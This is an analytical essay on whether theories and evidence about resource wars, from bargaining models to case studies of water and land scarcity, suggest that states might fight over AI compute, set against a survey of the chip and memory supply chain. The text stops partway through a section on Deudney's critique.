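# What research on resource wars implies for competition over AI compute

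## Compute, scarcity and the idea of a resource war

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, and governments now treat access to those chips as a matter of national security. Officials and analysts often call compute the new oil. Many people believe that states have gone to war over oil, so the comparison raises the worry that they might also go to war over compute if it now matters as much.

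Political scientists, economists and historians have studied for decades whether scarcity of oil, water, land or minerals leads states to fight. Their research can help test the worry that scarcity of compute could do the same, but applying it requires knowing what is scarce and what counts as a resource war.

### How compute is made

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. To design one, engineers at a firm such as Nvidia or AMD describe what the circuit should do, then use software to turn the description into a physical layout. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The primer puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 per cent, excluding Google, which keeps its own chips and rents out time on them. Each design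 follows the rules of one manufacturer's specific process, so Nvidia cannot simply send a finished layout to another manufacturer when its usual one is busy.

Workers and robots in that factory, called a fab, start with a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then exposes the coating to ultraviolet light in the pattern of a mask, and chemicals etch the pattern into the material underneath. Hundreds of such steps leave trillions of transistors on the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes machines that produce and steer it. ASML took more than 30 years to turn the concept into a commercially viable machine, according to *Computer creation and supply chains*, a University of Illinois course text. To produce the light, the machine hits 50,000 droplets of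 tin with a laser every second, two or three times each.

TSMC runs the most advanced chip factories, mainly in Taiwan. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, puts TSMC's share of advanced chip fabrication at about 90 per cent.

A fast processor is little use if data reaches it slowly, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Three firms make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix alone had roughly 57 per cent of the market in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026). Packaging then joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC dominates this step too, with its chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) technique.

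Packaged chips still have to go into servers, and the servers into data centres with cooling and very large power connections. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to estimates in IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*. The last input is electricity. *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes* (2026), written by Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts data centres at 4.4 per cent of US power use in 2023 and cites a projection that the figure will triple by 2028.

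Several of these stages are chokepoints, meaning places in a supply chain with so few suppliers or routes that whoever controls them can cut others off. The chokepoints for compute are mostly companies, whereas those for oil are mostly straits and pipelines.

### Where supply is tightest

Memory is the tightest stage of AI chip production in late 2026. Until early 2025 it was packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, while chip designers moved to products with far more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the earlier H200. By the end of 2025 memory made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from the newsletter techsoda (2026), cites an estimate by the market researcher TrendForce that the packaging shortfall would shrink from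 about 20 per cent early in 2026 to about 10 per cent by the end of the year.

Memory prices have also risen sharply. A 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the ordinary memory in PCs and servers, cost $8.70 under contract in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, according to Herbst's *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (2026). DDR5 became expensive largely because the three big producers moved capacity to HBM, the memory that sits beside an AI processor. Nvidia has responded by buying far ahead, and its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters. The company says multiyear memory deals account for most of the latest increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

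Memory constrains AI more than advanced fabs do, even though the fabs are just as concentrated and at least as hard to build, largely because AI already uses most of the supply of high-end memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging by value, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor wafers. Phone and PC makers used much of the rest of the wafers, and an AI firm that wants more can outbid them, whereas HBM has almost no buyers outside AI to outbid. There will be less room to do this as AI's share of advanced wafers grows. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in October that he expected demand for its advanced processes to stay strong, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

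A Stanford University course page from spring 2026 names energy, not memory, as the limit, on the grounds that energy capacity grows by 15 per cent a year and chip production by 45 per cent. The comparison is weaker than it looks because data centres use a small part of all electricity, so their supply can grow much faster than the total if they outbid other users, as chip designers do for wafers. But money cannot quickly secure a permit or a grid connection at a particular site, and this gives the Stanford view some force. TSMC sent a team to look at American data centres and their power supply. Wei reports in UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026) that the cloud companies are ready. TSMC sells to their suppliers, so he is not a neutral source, but it is also spending tens of billions of dollars a year on the assumption that he is right.

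Forecasts of how long the memory shortage will last depend a good deal on who makes them. SK Hynix warns that it could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory maker, expects no balance before the second half of 2028. Both firms have been earning record profits from the shortage. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, whom Herbst also cites, expects new fabs to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and points out that every previous memory boom ended when new supply arrived. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* (2026) puts the cost of a new memory fab at $15–20 billion and the wait at several years, so supply grows slowly but has no fixed limit of the kind that geology sets.

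### Three meanings of "scarce"

People who call compute scarce may mean any of three separate conditions: a shortage, concentrated supply, or a refusal to sell.

In a shortage, such as that of memory chips in 2026, there is not enough for all buyers, whatever their nationality. The research firm IDC forecasts that global smartphone shipments will fall 16.7 per cent this year. AI companies, meanwhile, keep buying memory at five times the old price. Their price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut purchases when the price rises by one per cent, appears to be much lower than that of phone makers.

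Concentration means there are few suppliers, and it can exist without a shortage. ASML, for example, would still be the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines in a year when it had some left unsold.

Denial is the refusal to let a particular buyer have the goods. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers, worth about $1.4 billion. New US export controls (legal limits on selling specified goods or technology to particular countries or users) then effectively closed the Chinese market, according to Epoch AI. In the second half of 2025, American chip designers bought nearly all of the world's HBM supply. Unlike a phone maker in Seoul, which can get more memory by paying more, a chip designer in Shanghai needs permission to buy HBM.

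These conditions interact. The United States could cut off HBM sales to China only because three firms make HBM and all three comply with American rules. With thirty suppliers in as many countries, a lot of HBM would still have reached China. A severe shortage can also feel like deliberate denial. Team Group's chief executive told investors that his company holds contracts but still cannot get the volume it needs, so it pays 30 to 50 per cent above the contract price on the open market. Suppliers that ration their output must choose which customers go without, and a government whose companies are served last may suspect, perhaps correctly, that the choice was political.

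The distinction matters for the question of war because a shortage leaves peaceful remedies open, while denial is meant to close them. Buyers who face a shortage can pay more for chips or pay for new factories. Some have reportedly offered to finance SK Hynix's production lines and even the lithography machines inside them. A state under denial has to find a substitute, smuggle, bargain or go without. If compute ever gives a government a reason to use force, the reason will probably be denial. Even then, the effect would be gradual, because denial cuts off each year's new chips but leaves existing ones running.

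### What counts as a resource war

A resource war is a war between states in which gaining or keeping a resource is a main reason for fighting. This definition is demanding because it depends on motive. If China invaded Taiwan to settle the island's political status and ended up holding TSMC's fabs, the effect on compute would be enormous, but the invasion would be a resource war only if the fabs had also been a main reason for it.

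An attacker may seek to capture a resource, which means taking it in order to use it, or to deny it to a rival, which means stopping the rival from using it, whether or not the attacker can use it. A state can deny a resource through law, as with export controls, or through force, as with a missile strike on a chip fab. People usually picture an oil war as capture, in which an army takes the wells and pumps the oil. Evidence that capture is seldom profitable would not show that denial is rare, because an attacker who only wants to deprive a rival doesn't need to keep anything working.

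Wars between states are too rare for some kinds of statistical analysis, so researchers often count militarized interstate disputes instead. These are episodes in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, including naval standoffs in which nobody fires. Most disputes end without a war, so a study that finds more disputes among states with oil does not show that those states fight more wars.

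States can also slide towards a conflict that none of them intended. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another less secure and prompt it to respond in kind. Buying up chips ahead of a feared cutoff might be one such effort.

Much of what people have read about resources and violence concerns civil wars, which differ from wars between states. In a civil war, an armed group fights its own government, often in a state too weak to police its territory. A resource can matter because rebels steal and sell it, or because people in a region feel cheated of the revenue. A government that attacks another country has to reckon with that country's army and allies, with sanctions, and with the cost of holding what it takes. Diamonds may well prolong a rebellion because a militia can dig them up and carry them over a border, but no militia could run a chip factory. A finding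 that oil or gems make civil war more likely is therefore weak evidence, at best, about whether states will fight over compute.

### Who calls compute the new oil

The most official version comes from the US State Department. Its Pax Silica initiative aims to secure AI supply chains among allies and partners, from minerals and energy to chips and logistics, according to Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026). Commentators repeat the line that the last century ran on oil and steel while "the 21st century runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". LexisNexis' *Pax Silica* attributes the words to Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, and CSIS places them in the prologue to the declaration that member countries signed. The body of the declaration is more restrained, and in the passage that Gizmodo quotes, the signatories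 encourage one another to partner on parts of the technology supply chain.

Yacoubian and Zabin take the slogan as a premise and ask what would follow for American policy in the Gulf. They see real parallels between oil and compute, since both need huge investment up front, attract export controls, and serve armies as well as civilian economies. They also note a difference that counts against expecting wars of conquest, which is that compute has no single geographic point of capture. It depends on several chokepoints, which they think leaves it open to pressure but hard for any one power to dominate by embargo. They treat war as a danger to data centres. They recall the 2019 drone strikes that disrupted nearly half of Saudi oil production and warn that Iran or its allies could attack computing facilities in the same way, which would deny others compute by force. They advise Washington to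 expect closer ties with the Gulf and plan for them.

IAPS makes the fullest case that compute resembles oil, arguing that both are valuable, concentrated, controllable and scarce. This list separates meanings of scarcity that others blur. IAPS takes its historical example from the Second World War, when oil gave the Allies an advantage over Germany and, after the American embargo of 1941, over Japan. It concludes that governments can control compute for strategic advantage. It does not discuss how Japan responded to the embargo, which is the part of the history that matters most for a theory of resource wars.

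The essay's evidence for shortage includes the price of a flagship Nvidia chip, which is three times what it was five years ago, after inflation. That figure should be read with care because the chip is also far better, and the same essay says that hardware has steadily become more cost-effective, so a given amount of computing now costs less. Buyers want more than they can get, but that is different from a resource running out.

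An academic version appeared in the journal *International Affairs*. In *Digital oil*, Russell and McGravey (2025) argue that oil is a better guide to AI policy than the more common comparison with nuclear technology. They draw on oil for examples of how governments have managed trade, regulation and partnerships with private companies. Of the four, theirs is the most direct about rivalry over resources. They want international bodies to oversee access to the raw materials for chips, to ease geopolitical competition.

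So the oil analogy is mostly used to argue about access and policy, and the people who use it don't give enough support for a forecast of wars to seize compute. That forecast would be justified only if oil has been a main reason for states to fight, and if compute resembles oil in whatever respect made them fight, which may be something other than its value.

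## Theories of why states would fight over a scarce resource

A war over an oilfield kills people on both sides, costs both governments money, and may wreck the oilfield. If both governments could foresee how the war would end, they would do better to agree on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that any account of war between rational states has to explain why they fail to reach such an agreement. The resource's value alone cannot explain this failure, because a more valuable resource is also worth more when divided, sold or leased.

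In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state, so both would be better off with any split that gives each more than $30.

These deals still exist when the prize is bigger. With $1,000 at stake and the same costs, war is worth $480 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each of them between $480 and $520. But a bigger prize leaves much less room for error. If each state wrongly puts its own chance of winning at 55 per cent, each will demand at least $35 of a $100 prize, and they can still agree. With $1,000 at stake, each will demand at least $530, and no split can satisfy both.

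Such errors are one of the two main reasons Fearon gives for why rational states go to war. Governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have an incentive to exaggerate both, so talking may not correct the errors. The other reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer to war fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. This can cause a war even when both sides agree on the odds of winning.

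### A deal that one side cannot promise to keep

Suppose states A and B contest a prize worth 100 in each of two periods. Fighting a war reduces A's payoff by 10, and the winner keeps the prize for all remaining periods. A is declining, and its chance of winning a war will fall to 0.3 by the second period.

In the second period, war would be worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to A, so B will leave it only 20. In the first period, the most B can give up is the whole prize, 100. Peace can therefore offer A at most 100 + 20 = 120. Whether A accepts depends on its chance of winning now:

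- At 0.6, war now is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to A. Peace can offer more, so it can hold.
- At 0.7, war now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. Peace cannot match that, and A attacks.

The war in the second case is still wasteful. If B also loses 10 by fighting, it can expect 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50, and the two states together get 180 out of a possible 200. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 70 in each period, which would leave A with 140 and B with 60. But in the second period, A can get only 20 by fighting, so B has no reason to hand over 70. A knows this in advance, and no court or police force can make B keep the deal.

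State A can reason this way without expecting an invasion, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once B is stronger. Fearon applies this argument to the 1991 Gulf War, which he reads as an attempt to stop Iraq from gaining bargaining power over countries that needed oil.

His general version has no last period. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c the declining state's cost of war, and δ the weight, between 0 and 1, that states put on the next period relative to this one. The declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero, so a very patient state would fight over even a modest decline, because it would bear the cost of war only once but the worse terms forever.

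Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem. One arises when states bargain over something that itself confers power, such as high ground on a border. The state that gives it up will be weaker in the next round of bargaining. Powell also describes a separate reason a state may go to war, which is that arming indefinitely to deter a threat would cost more than fighting to remove it.

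Compute could confer power in the same way if AI becomes important to armies. A state that cannot buy advanced chips may then expect to fall behind the state that restricts them, and could see a reason to act early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a race for artificial superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state reaches it. That conclusion depends on superintelligence bringing a large and sudden military advantage. If each year's chips add only a little to a state's strength, the situation looks more like the case with 0.6 than the one with 0.7.

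Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by transferring part of its new strength to its rival, as European powers did when they compensated one another with territory. Chips suit such transfers because they are easy to deliver in small amounts and a seller cannot easily take them back after delivery. A shipment is therefore a more credible concession than a promise of future sales, although the chips age and the buyer will soon need another such promise.

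### When a resource is running out

The prize stays the same size in Fearon's model, but *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) lets it shrink. One country owns a finite stock of a resource and a second country buys from it. In each period the buyer decides how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. If it attacks, it captures a share of what is left, and the war destroys the rest.

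The buyer's incentive to attack depends on the price elasticity of demand, or how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises. Suppose supply falls by 10 per cent. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, the price rises by about 23 per cent, so the total value of what remains on sale rises by about 11 per cent (0.9 × 1.23 = 1.11). With an elasticity of 2, the price rises by only about 5 per cent, and total value falls by about 5 per cent.

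When the price elasticity of demand for a resource is below 1, a buyer's total spending on it rises as the resource runs out, so the buyer has more to gain by seizing the stock. The opposite holds when elasticity is above 1. Acemoglu and colleagues treat elasticity below 1 as the realistic case for oil, citing estimates of 0.01 to 0.1 in the short run and a higher figure, still below 1, in the long run.

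Market structure also matters. Suppose first that many small firms own the resource and none can affect the price. In peacetime they sell at a pace that makes the price rise at the rate of interest, because otherwise they would gain by selling sooner or later. This is the Hotelling rule, named after the economist Harold Hotelling. But if the firms expect the buyer to invade in ten years, they will sell everything before then, because the buyer would take whatever was left. The buyer can foresee this and has to attack earlier to find anything worth taking, which leads the firms to sell even earlier.

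Acemoglu and colleagues describe this process as the unravelling of peace. War breaks out in the first period if demand is inelastic, the buyer can capture most of the stock, and nothing limits how fast firms can extract it. This happens even if war would ruin the seller's country, because no single firm can prevent it by holding back. Limits on the speed of extraction only delay the war.

In the second version of the model, a government controls sales and can prevent wars that competing firms could not. It offers the buyer a price and quantity in each period, on terms just good enough to keep the peace. If demand is inelastic, it also sells more slowly than the Hotelling rule implies, so that the buyer's temptation to attack grows more slowly.

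Government control of resource sales can also cause wars that competition among sellers would have avoided. The selling government cannot commit to good terms in the future, so the buyer has to stay armed to keep getting them. The seller in effect pays for those arms by offering better terms, and if that becomes too expensive, it may prefer to let the war happen.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate both points with the War of the Pacific, which Chile fought against Bolivia and Peru from 1879 to 1884. The countries fought over deposits of nitrates and guano, which farmers used as fertiliser. British farmers kept buying when prices rose, a sign of inelastic demand. Chile and Bolivia had agreed in 1866 to split the revenue from guano, and in 1872 to regulate the industry together. Acemoglu and colleagues think the failure of this arrangement helped to start the war. The case fits their model,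 but they chose it as an illustration, and it fits Fearon's account of unenforceable deals just as well.

The model is driven mainly by shrinking supply, but the supply of compute is growing. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, a 10 per cent increase in supply cuts the total value of compute by about 9 per cent, so growth should make seizure less attractive. If the elasticity is 2, the same increase raises total value by about 5 per cent. AI firms kept buying memory at five times the old price, which suggests that their demand is inelastic. But those purchases are a rough guide at best, because the firms' demand was also rising fast and the model holds demand fixed.

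Only some of the model's other assumptions fit compute. Export controls bring the market closer to the version in which a government controls sales. In that version, the two sides can reach a bargain, but the buyer has a reason to arm to get better terms. The model's seller, however, has no use for the resource and wants only to be paid. The United States uses most of the world's AI compute and restricts sales because of what China might do with the chips, so a higher price would not settle the dispute. The model also assumes that the attacker can keep most of what it seizes, but a chip fab is much easier to ruin than oil in the ground.

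### Expecting to be cut off

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the buyer worries about having to spend more and more on the resource. A state may worry more that its supplier will stop selling, and Dale Copeland's theory of trade expectations centres on that fear.

Copeland (1996), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, summarises a long-running debate among political scientists about whether trade makes war less likely. Liberals hold that it does, because states gain more from trading than from aggression. Realists, who stress power and insecurity, hold that dependence makes war more likely. According to *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay on Copeland's later book, realists reason that a dependent state is vulnerable and may try to end that vulnerability by seizing the resources and markets it needs.

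In *Economic Interdependence and War*, Copeland argues that which side is right depends on what a state expects of future trade. A dependent state that expects trade to continue has good reason to keep the peace. One that expects to lose access to raw materials and markets has more reason to start a crisis while it still can. The standard example is Japan in 1941, after the American oil embargo.

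As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose imports are worth 40 a year to a state while they flow, and a cutoff would cost it 60 a year because it has built its industry around them. If the state puts the chance of continued trade at 90 per cent, peace is worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 = 30 a year. If it puts the chance at 30 per cent, peace is worth 12 − 42 = −30. Current trade is the same in both cases, but in the second the state may prefer a risky war that it would have rejected in the first. A state that had never depended on the imports would not have this reason to fight.

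Efforts to escape this position can make it worse. Hu (2021), a Chinese review of the book, highlights Copeland's "trade-security dilemma". A state that doubts its access to a resource may build up forces to protect that access. Its suppliers then see it as more dangerous and restrict trade, which confirms the original fear.

Gartzke doubts that Copeland's theory is as new as it looks. He sees it as still an argument about opportunity cost, in which a state holds back because it would lose trade by fighting. That trade always lies in the future, so he sees no real difference between a state that trades now and one that will trade only if peace lasts. This weakens Copeland's claim to have found a new cause of war, but it doesn't change the practical advice much, because both men would look beyond current trade figures to the trade that leaders expect.

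If Copeland is right, the danger of conflict over compute depends on how Chinese leaders expect access to change and how quickly they think they can replace foreign chips. Growth in world supply won't reassure them if they expect others to get nearly all of it, because that growth would shrink their share faster. A predictable rule that let some sales continue might calm them more than a large one-off sale. The danger would be greatest after leaders lose confidence in imports and before domestic fabs can replace those imports. If those fabs succeed, the dependence on foreign chips that creates the danger in Copeland's theory would fade.

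### Protecting a supply and threatening a rival

*How Oil Influences U.S. National Security* (Glaser 2013) describes ways in which a country's need for oil can lead to conflict, including some in which no country wants to take another's oil. For example, armies run on oil, so a threat to a state's imports also threatens its ability to defend itself.

A state that imports oil across a distant sea may build a navy to protect its tankers, but the same ships could blockade another country or support a landing on its coast. That country feels less safe and builds up its own fleet, which puts the tankers at greater risk than before. Glaser calls this an access-driven security dilemma. He thought many of the threats related to Persian Gulf oil had declined by 2013, while new ones were emerging in Northeast Asia.

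Fearon doubts that a security dilemma alone can explain war. He accepts that it can produce arms races and competition for territory, but asks why the two states could not still find a bargain that avoids the losses of war. An explanation would have to show why they could not signal their intentions, if they blundered into war, or why no deal was available, if they entered it knowingly. One possible explanation is a commitment problem, in which the arms race shifts power so quickly that one side prefers to fight before it falls behind.

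A state that fears being cut off from compute may protect itself through economic measures, such as stockpiling chips or subsidising its own fabs. These should alarm rivals less than a navy, which can blockade them. But many of the same chips can serve armies as well as businesses, so a rival may treat a civilian building programme as military preparation. Similarly, the United States may intend its export controls to protect its lead, while China may see them as an attempt to hold it down and respond by building faster. On Glaser's account, we should expect a race in fabs and stockpiles, along with more military activity around Taiwan. The account gives less reason to expect a deliberate attack to capture chips.

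### Why buying is usually cheaper

The commercial-peace argument is that a state has little to gain by conquering a resource it can buy. The usual reason given is that war would interrupt trade. The model of Acemoglu and colleagues, though built to explain wars, implies a second reason. In the simplest case, the attacker captures all of the resource intact and then consumes exactly as much as it would have bought in peacetime. It gains only the money it would have paid, minus the cost of its arms.

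If a country pays 30 a year for chips that bring it 100 a year of benefit, conquering the supplier would gain it at most 30 a year, because it already has the use of the chips. In practice the gain would be much smaller, since the conqueror would still have to pay for the machines, materials and staff that make the chips. Oil is a more tempting target because a barrel from a good field sells for far more than it costs to pump.

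If no one will sell it chips, a country that has none could gain up to 100 by taking them, more than three times as much as a country that can buy them. Copeland and the liberals therefore disagree less than they seem to, because the argument that buying is cheaper than conquest assumes that someone will sell. Even when no one will, conquest has to yield more than the country's best alternative. If smuggling, renting computing time abroad and using inferior domestic chips together give the country 60 a year after costs, the most it can gain by force is 40.

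Other buyers of a scarce resource have reasons to prevent a war over it. In the model in *Oil, Blood, and Strategy* (de Soysa, Gartzke and Lie, 2011), oil wars would damage everyone who depends on a stable market, so powerful importers protect oil states from attack. With that protection, an oil state can be more aggressive towards its neighbours.

If the commercial argument applies to compute, the United States and other large customers would have a strong reason to defend Taiwan for as long as they rely on its fabs. China would share some of their interest in keeping the fabs running while it could still buy from them. As export controls tighten, China has less to lose from a stoppage, while its rivals still have a great deal to lose. The argument therefore explains why Taiwan has protectors better than it explains why China would hold back. It also applies better to seizing the fabs than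 to denying rivals access to them.

### What has to come from evidence

These models do not supply values for their most important quantities. In Fearon's example, war follows if a state's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3, but not if it falls from 0.6. Nobody can look up that chance for a real state, and leaders act on their own guesses. They would also have to guess how much power an additional thousand chips would bring. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues depends on what share of a resource an attacker can keep, which has to be estimated from past occupations. It also assumes that the buyer has no substitute technology, a possibility they leave to later work.

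Another weakness of Copeland's theory is that an analyst who already knows a state went to war can usually find evidence that its leaders were pessimistic about trade. A fair test has to establish what leaders expected before they decided whether to fight, and include the pessimists who stayed at peace.

Even perfect measurements might not predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one dispute led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon grants that states always have secrets and never have anyone to enforce their agreements, so neither fact can explain why bargaining fails one year and succeeds the next. He also leaves out irrational leaders and domestic politics. Acemoglu and colleagues leave out domestic politics too, although they note that a small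 elite may collect the income from a resource while ordinary citizens bear the burden of a war over it.

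## Case studies of environmental scarcity and counts of water disputes

Between 1990 and 1993, thirty researchers from ten countries examined whether shortages of land, water, forests and fish had led to violence in poorer countries. Thomas Homer-Dixon, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, led the work and reported the results in *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict* (1994). The researchers began with three hypotheses: that shrinking supplies would drive states into resource wars, that people leaving areas of scarcity would clash with ethnic groups where they settled, and that scarcity would lead to rebellion by making people poorer and governments weaker. Only the first concerns war between states, and it is the one the team found little support for.

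### How shortages arise and turn violent

Homer-Dixon's team studied how much of renewable resources, such as cropland and rivers, was available to particular groups of people. Deligiannis (2010) describes the three sources of scarcity in the team's model in *The Evolution of Environment-Conflict Research*. Supply-induced scarcity comes from damage or depletion, as when soil erodes. Demand-induced scarcity comes from population growth or higher use per person. Structural scarcity comes from unequal access, when a few people take a large share.

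Suppose 1,000 families farm 1,000 hectares, one hectare each. If erosion ruins 200 hectares, each family has 0.8 hectares. If the number of families grows to 1,250 instead, each also has 0.8. If a tenth of the original families take half the land, the other 900 have about 0.56 each, even though the amount of land and the number of families haven't changed. If all three happen together, the poorer families have about 0.36 each.

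The sources of scarcity also reinforce one another. In resource capture, depletion and population growth encourage powerful groups to take more of what is left. Homer-Dixon's example is the Senegal River, which divides Senegal from Mauritania. After a drought in the 1970s, governments in the region planned two dams that would allow more irrigation, and land along the river became much more valuable. Mauritania's elite, mainly white Moors, then rewrote the land law and effectively ended the rights of black Mauritanians to farm, herd and fish on the bank. In spring 1989, Mauritanians killed Senegalese farmers in the valley, and ethnic violence spread through both countries. Several hundred people died, and Mauritania expelled about 70,000 of its black citizens to Senegal.

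In ecological marginalization, unequal access to land and population growth push poor people onto fragile land, which their farming damages. In the Philippines, for example, a small class of landowners held much of the best lowland while the population grew by 2.5 to 3 per cent a year. Millions of landless labourers moved to steep hillsides and cleared the forest with fire. The soil washed away, harvests fell, and the hardship contributed to an insurgency.

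In both countries the shortage worked through laws, migration and poverty. Homer-Dixon found that people rarely fought directly over the scarce resource itself.

### Why states seldom fought over renewable resources

The project did look at one war between states, the 1969 "Soccer War" between El Salvador and Honduras. Homer-Dixon traces it to landless Salvadoran peasants who had migrated into Honduras, so he counts it as evidence for his hypotheses about migration and poverty. He also used Arthur Westing's list of twelve twentieth-century conflicts involving resources. Oil or minerals were at issue in ten of them. The other two were the Soccer War and the "Cod War" of 1972–73 between Britain and Iceland, which involved very little violence.

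Homer-Dixon offers two reasons why states fight less over renewable resources. They can quickly turn oil and metal ores into military power, whereas captured cropland may take years to produce wealth that a government can use. The countries that depend most on cropland and fish also tend to be poor, so they are less able to attack anyone.

Neither reason applies well to compute. Armies can use AI chips fairly directly, and the governments competing for them are among the richest and best armed in the world. The peaceful record on cropland and forests is therefore weak evidence that states would not fight over chips.

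He thought river water was the most likely exception, because one country's use can reduce what reaches the next. But Schwartz, Deligiannis and Homer-Dixon (2000), in *The Environment and Violent Conflict*, argue that the danger arises only when the upstream country threatens to cut the flow substantially, the two countries have a history of antagonism, and the downstream country believes it is stronger. Very few river basins meet all these conditions.

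Lesotho and South Africa came close to a war over water. South Africa tried for thirty years to persuade Lesotho to let it divert water from the mountains. In 1986 it backed a military coup in Lesotho, and within months the new government agreed to a huge water project. South Africa said it had acted because Lesotho was sheltering African National Congress guerrillas. Homer-Dixon accepts that this was a key reason but infers, mainly from the timing of the agreement, that water was another.

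Egypt and Ethiopia also looked at risk of war over the Nile. In 1980 the Egyptian president, Anwar el-Sadat, threatened force if Ethiopia blocked Egypt's share of the water. Ethiopia later spent fourteen years building a very large dam on the Blue Nile, which it opened in 2025. Throughout construction, Egypt protested but did not attack the dam.

### The missing peaceful cases

The Toronto team deliberately chose places where scarcity and violence seemed to be connected. Gleditsch (1998) criticised this practice in *Armed Conflict and the Environment*. It is known as selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome the research is trying to explain.

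The problem is easiest to see with all the possible cases laid out. Suppose there are 220 societies, divided as follows (the numbers are again invented):

| | Violence | No violence |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe scarcity** | 12 | 108 |
| **Little scarcity** | 10 | 90 |

Violence broke out in 12 of the 120 societies with severe scarcity and in 10 of the 100 others. The rate is 10 per cent in both groups, so scarcity is not associated with any extra risk. If there were the same 12 violent societies with severe scarcity but only 12 peaceful ones instead of 108, the rate among them would be 50 per cent, five times the rate in the others. A team that studied only those 12 violent cases would read the same histories in both situations and could not tell a large effect from none.

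Marc Levy had raised a similar objection in 1995, arguing that researchers should compare societies with similar environmental problems but different amounts of violence. In *Environment and Security*, an exchange of letters with Levy from the winter of 1995–96, Homer-Dixon replied that this would hold the supposed cause constant. He was right, because Levy's comparison would fill in only the top row of the table, the cases with scarcity. It could help show why scarcity turns violent in some places and not in others. To find out whether scarcity raises the risk of violence, researchers also need the bottom row, the cases without scarcity.

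Homer-Dixon also thought it wasteful to study peaceful cases early on, before anyone knew what to look for in them. By 1995 his team had added one peaceful case, Indonesia. Levy accepted that close study of single cases could reveal how scarcity leads to violence, but doubted that it could show scarcity was an important cause. Weak political institutions might matter more, and he saw no way to test this when every case had both severe scarcity and serious violence.

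Schwartz and his co-authors answer by distinguishing a causal effect from a causal mechanism. Scientists knew for many years that smoking was correlated with cancer, which was evidence of an effect, before they worked out the mechanism by which it produced the disease. On this defence, the Toronto researchers were looking for mechanisms and never claimed to measure how powerful scarcity was compared with other causes.

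This is a good defence of the case studies, but not of the forecast that came with them. Homer-Dixon predicted in 1994 that scarcity would bring an upsurge of violence in the following decades. To predict that, he needed some idea of how much violence increases when scarcity gets worse, which his cases could not measure.

Gleditsch also complained that the literature neglected politics and economics and that some of its models were too complex to test. Schwartz and colleagues reply that their model includes the strength of the state, though they agree that it could cover democracy more fully. According to Deligiannis, Gleditsch cites statistical comparisons across countries in which falling supply and rising demand had little influence on conflict compared with political and economic conditions. Those comparisons used crude environmental data, so they might have missed a real effect.

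The choice of cases weakens the finding about war between states much less. To test that hypothesis, the team studied water in the Jordan and Nile basins and in southern Africa, all places where a water war seemed plausible. If anything, studying the likeliest places should make such wars look more common than they are. Levy thought most of the project's conclusions were too vague to be useful, but he called this one the closest to a categorical result, although he credited an earlier book with stating it more clearly.

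### Trade, power and the origins of scarcity

The political scientist Daniel Deudney published an argument against the idea of environmental wars in 1990, before the Toronto cases appeared, and a shorter version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991. He objected to treating environmental damage as a threat to national security at all, because people seldom intend it, it often crosses borders, and armies are badly suited to repairing it.

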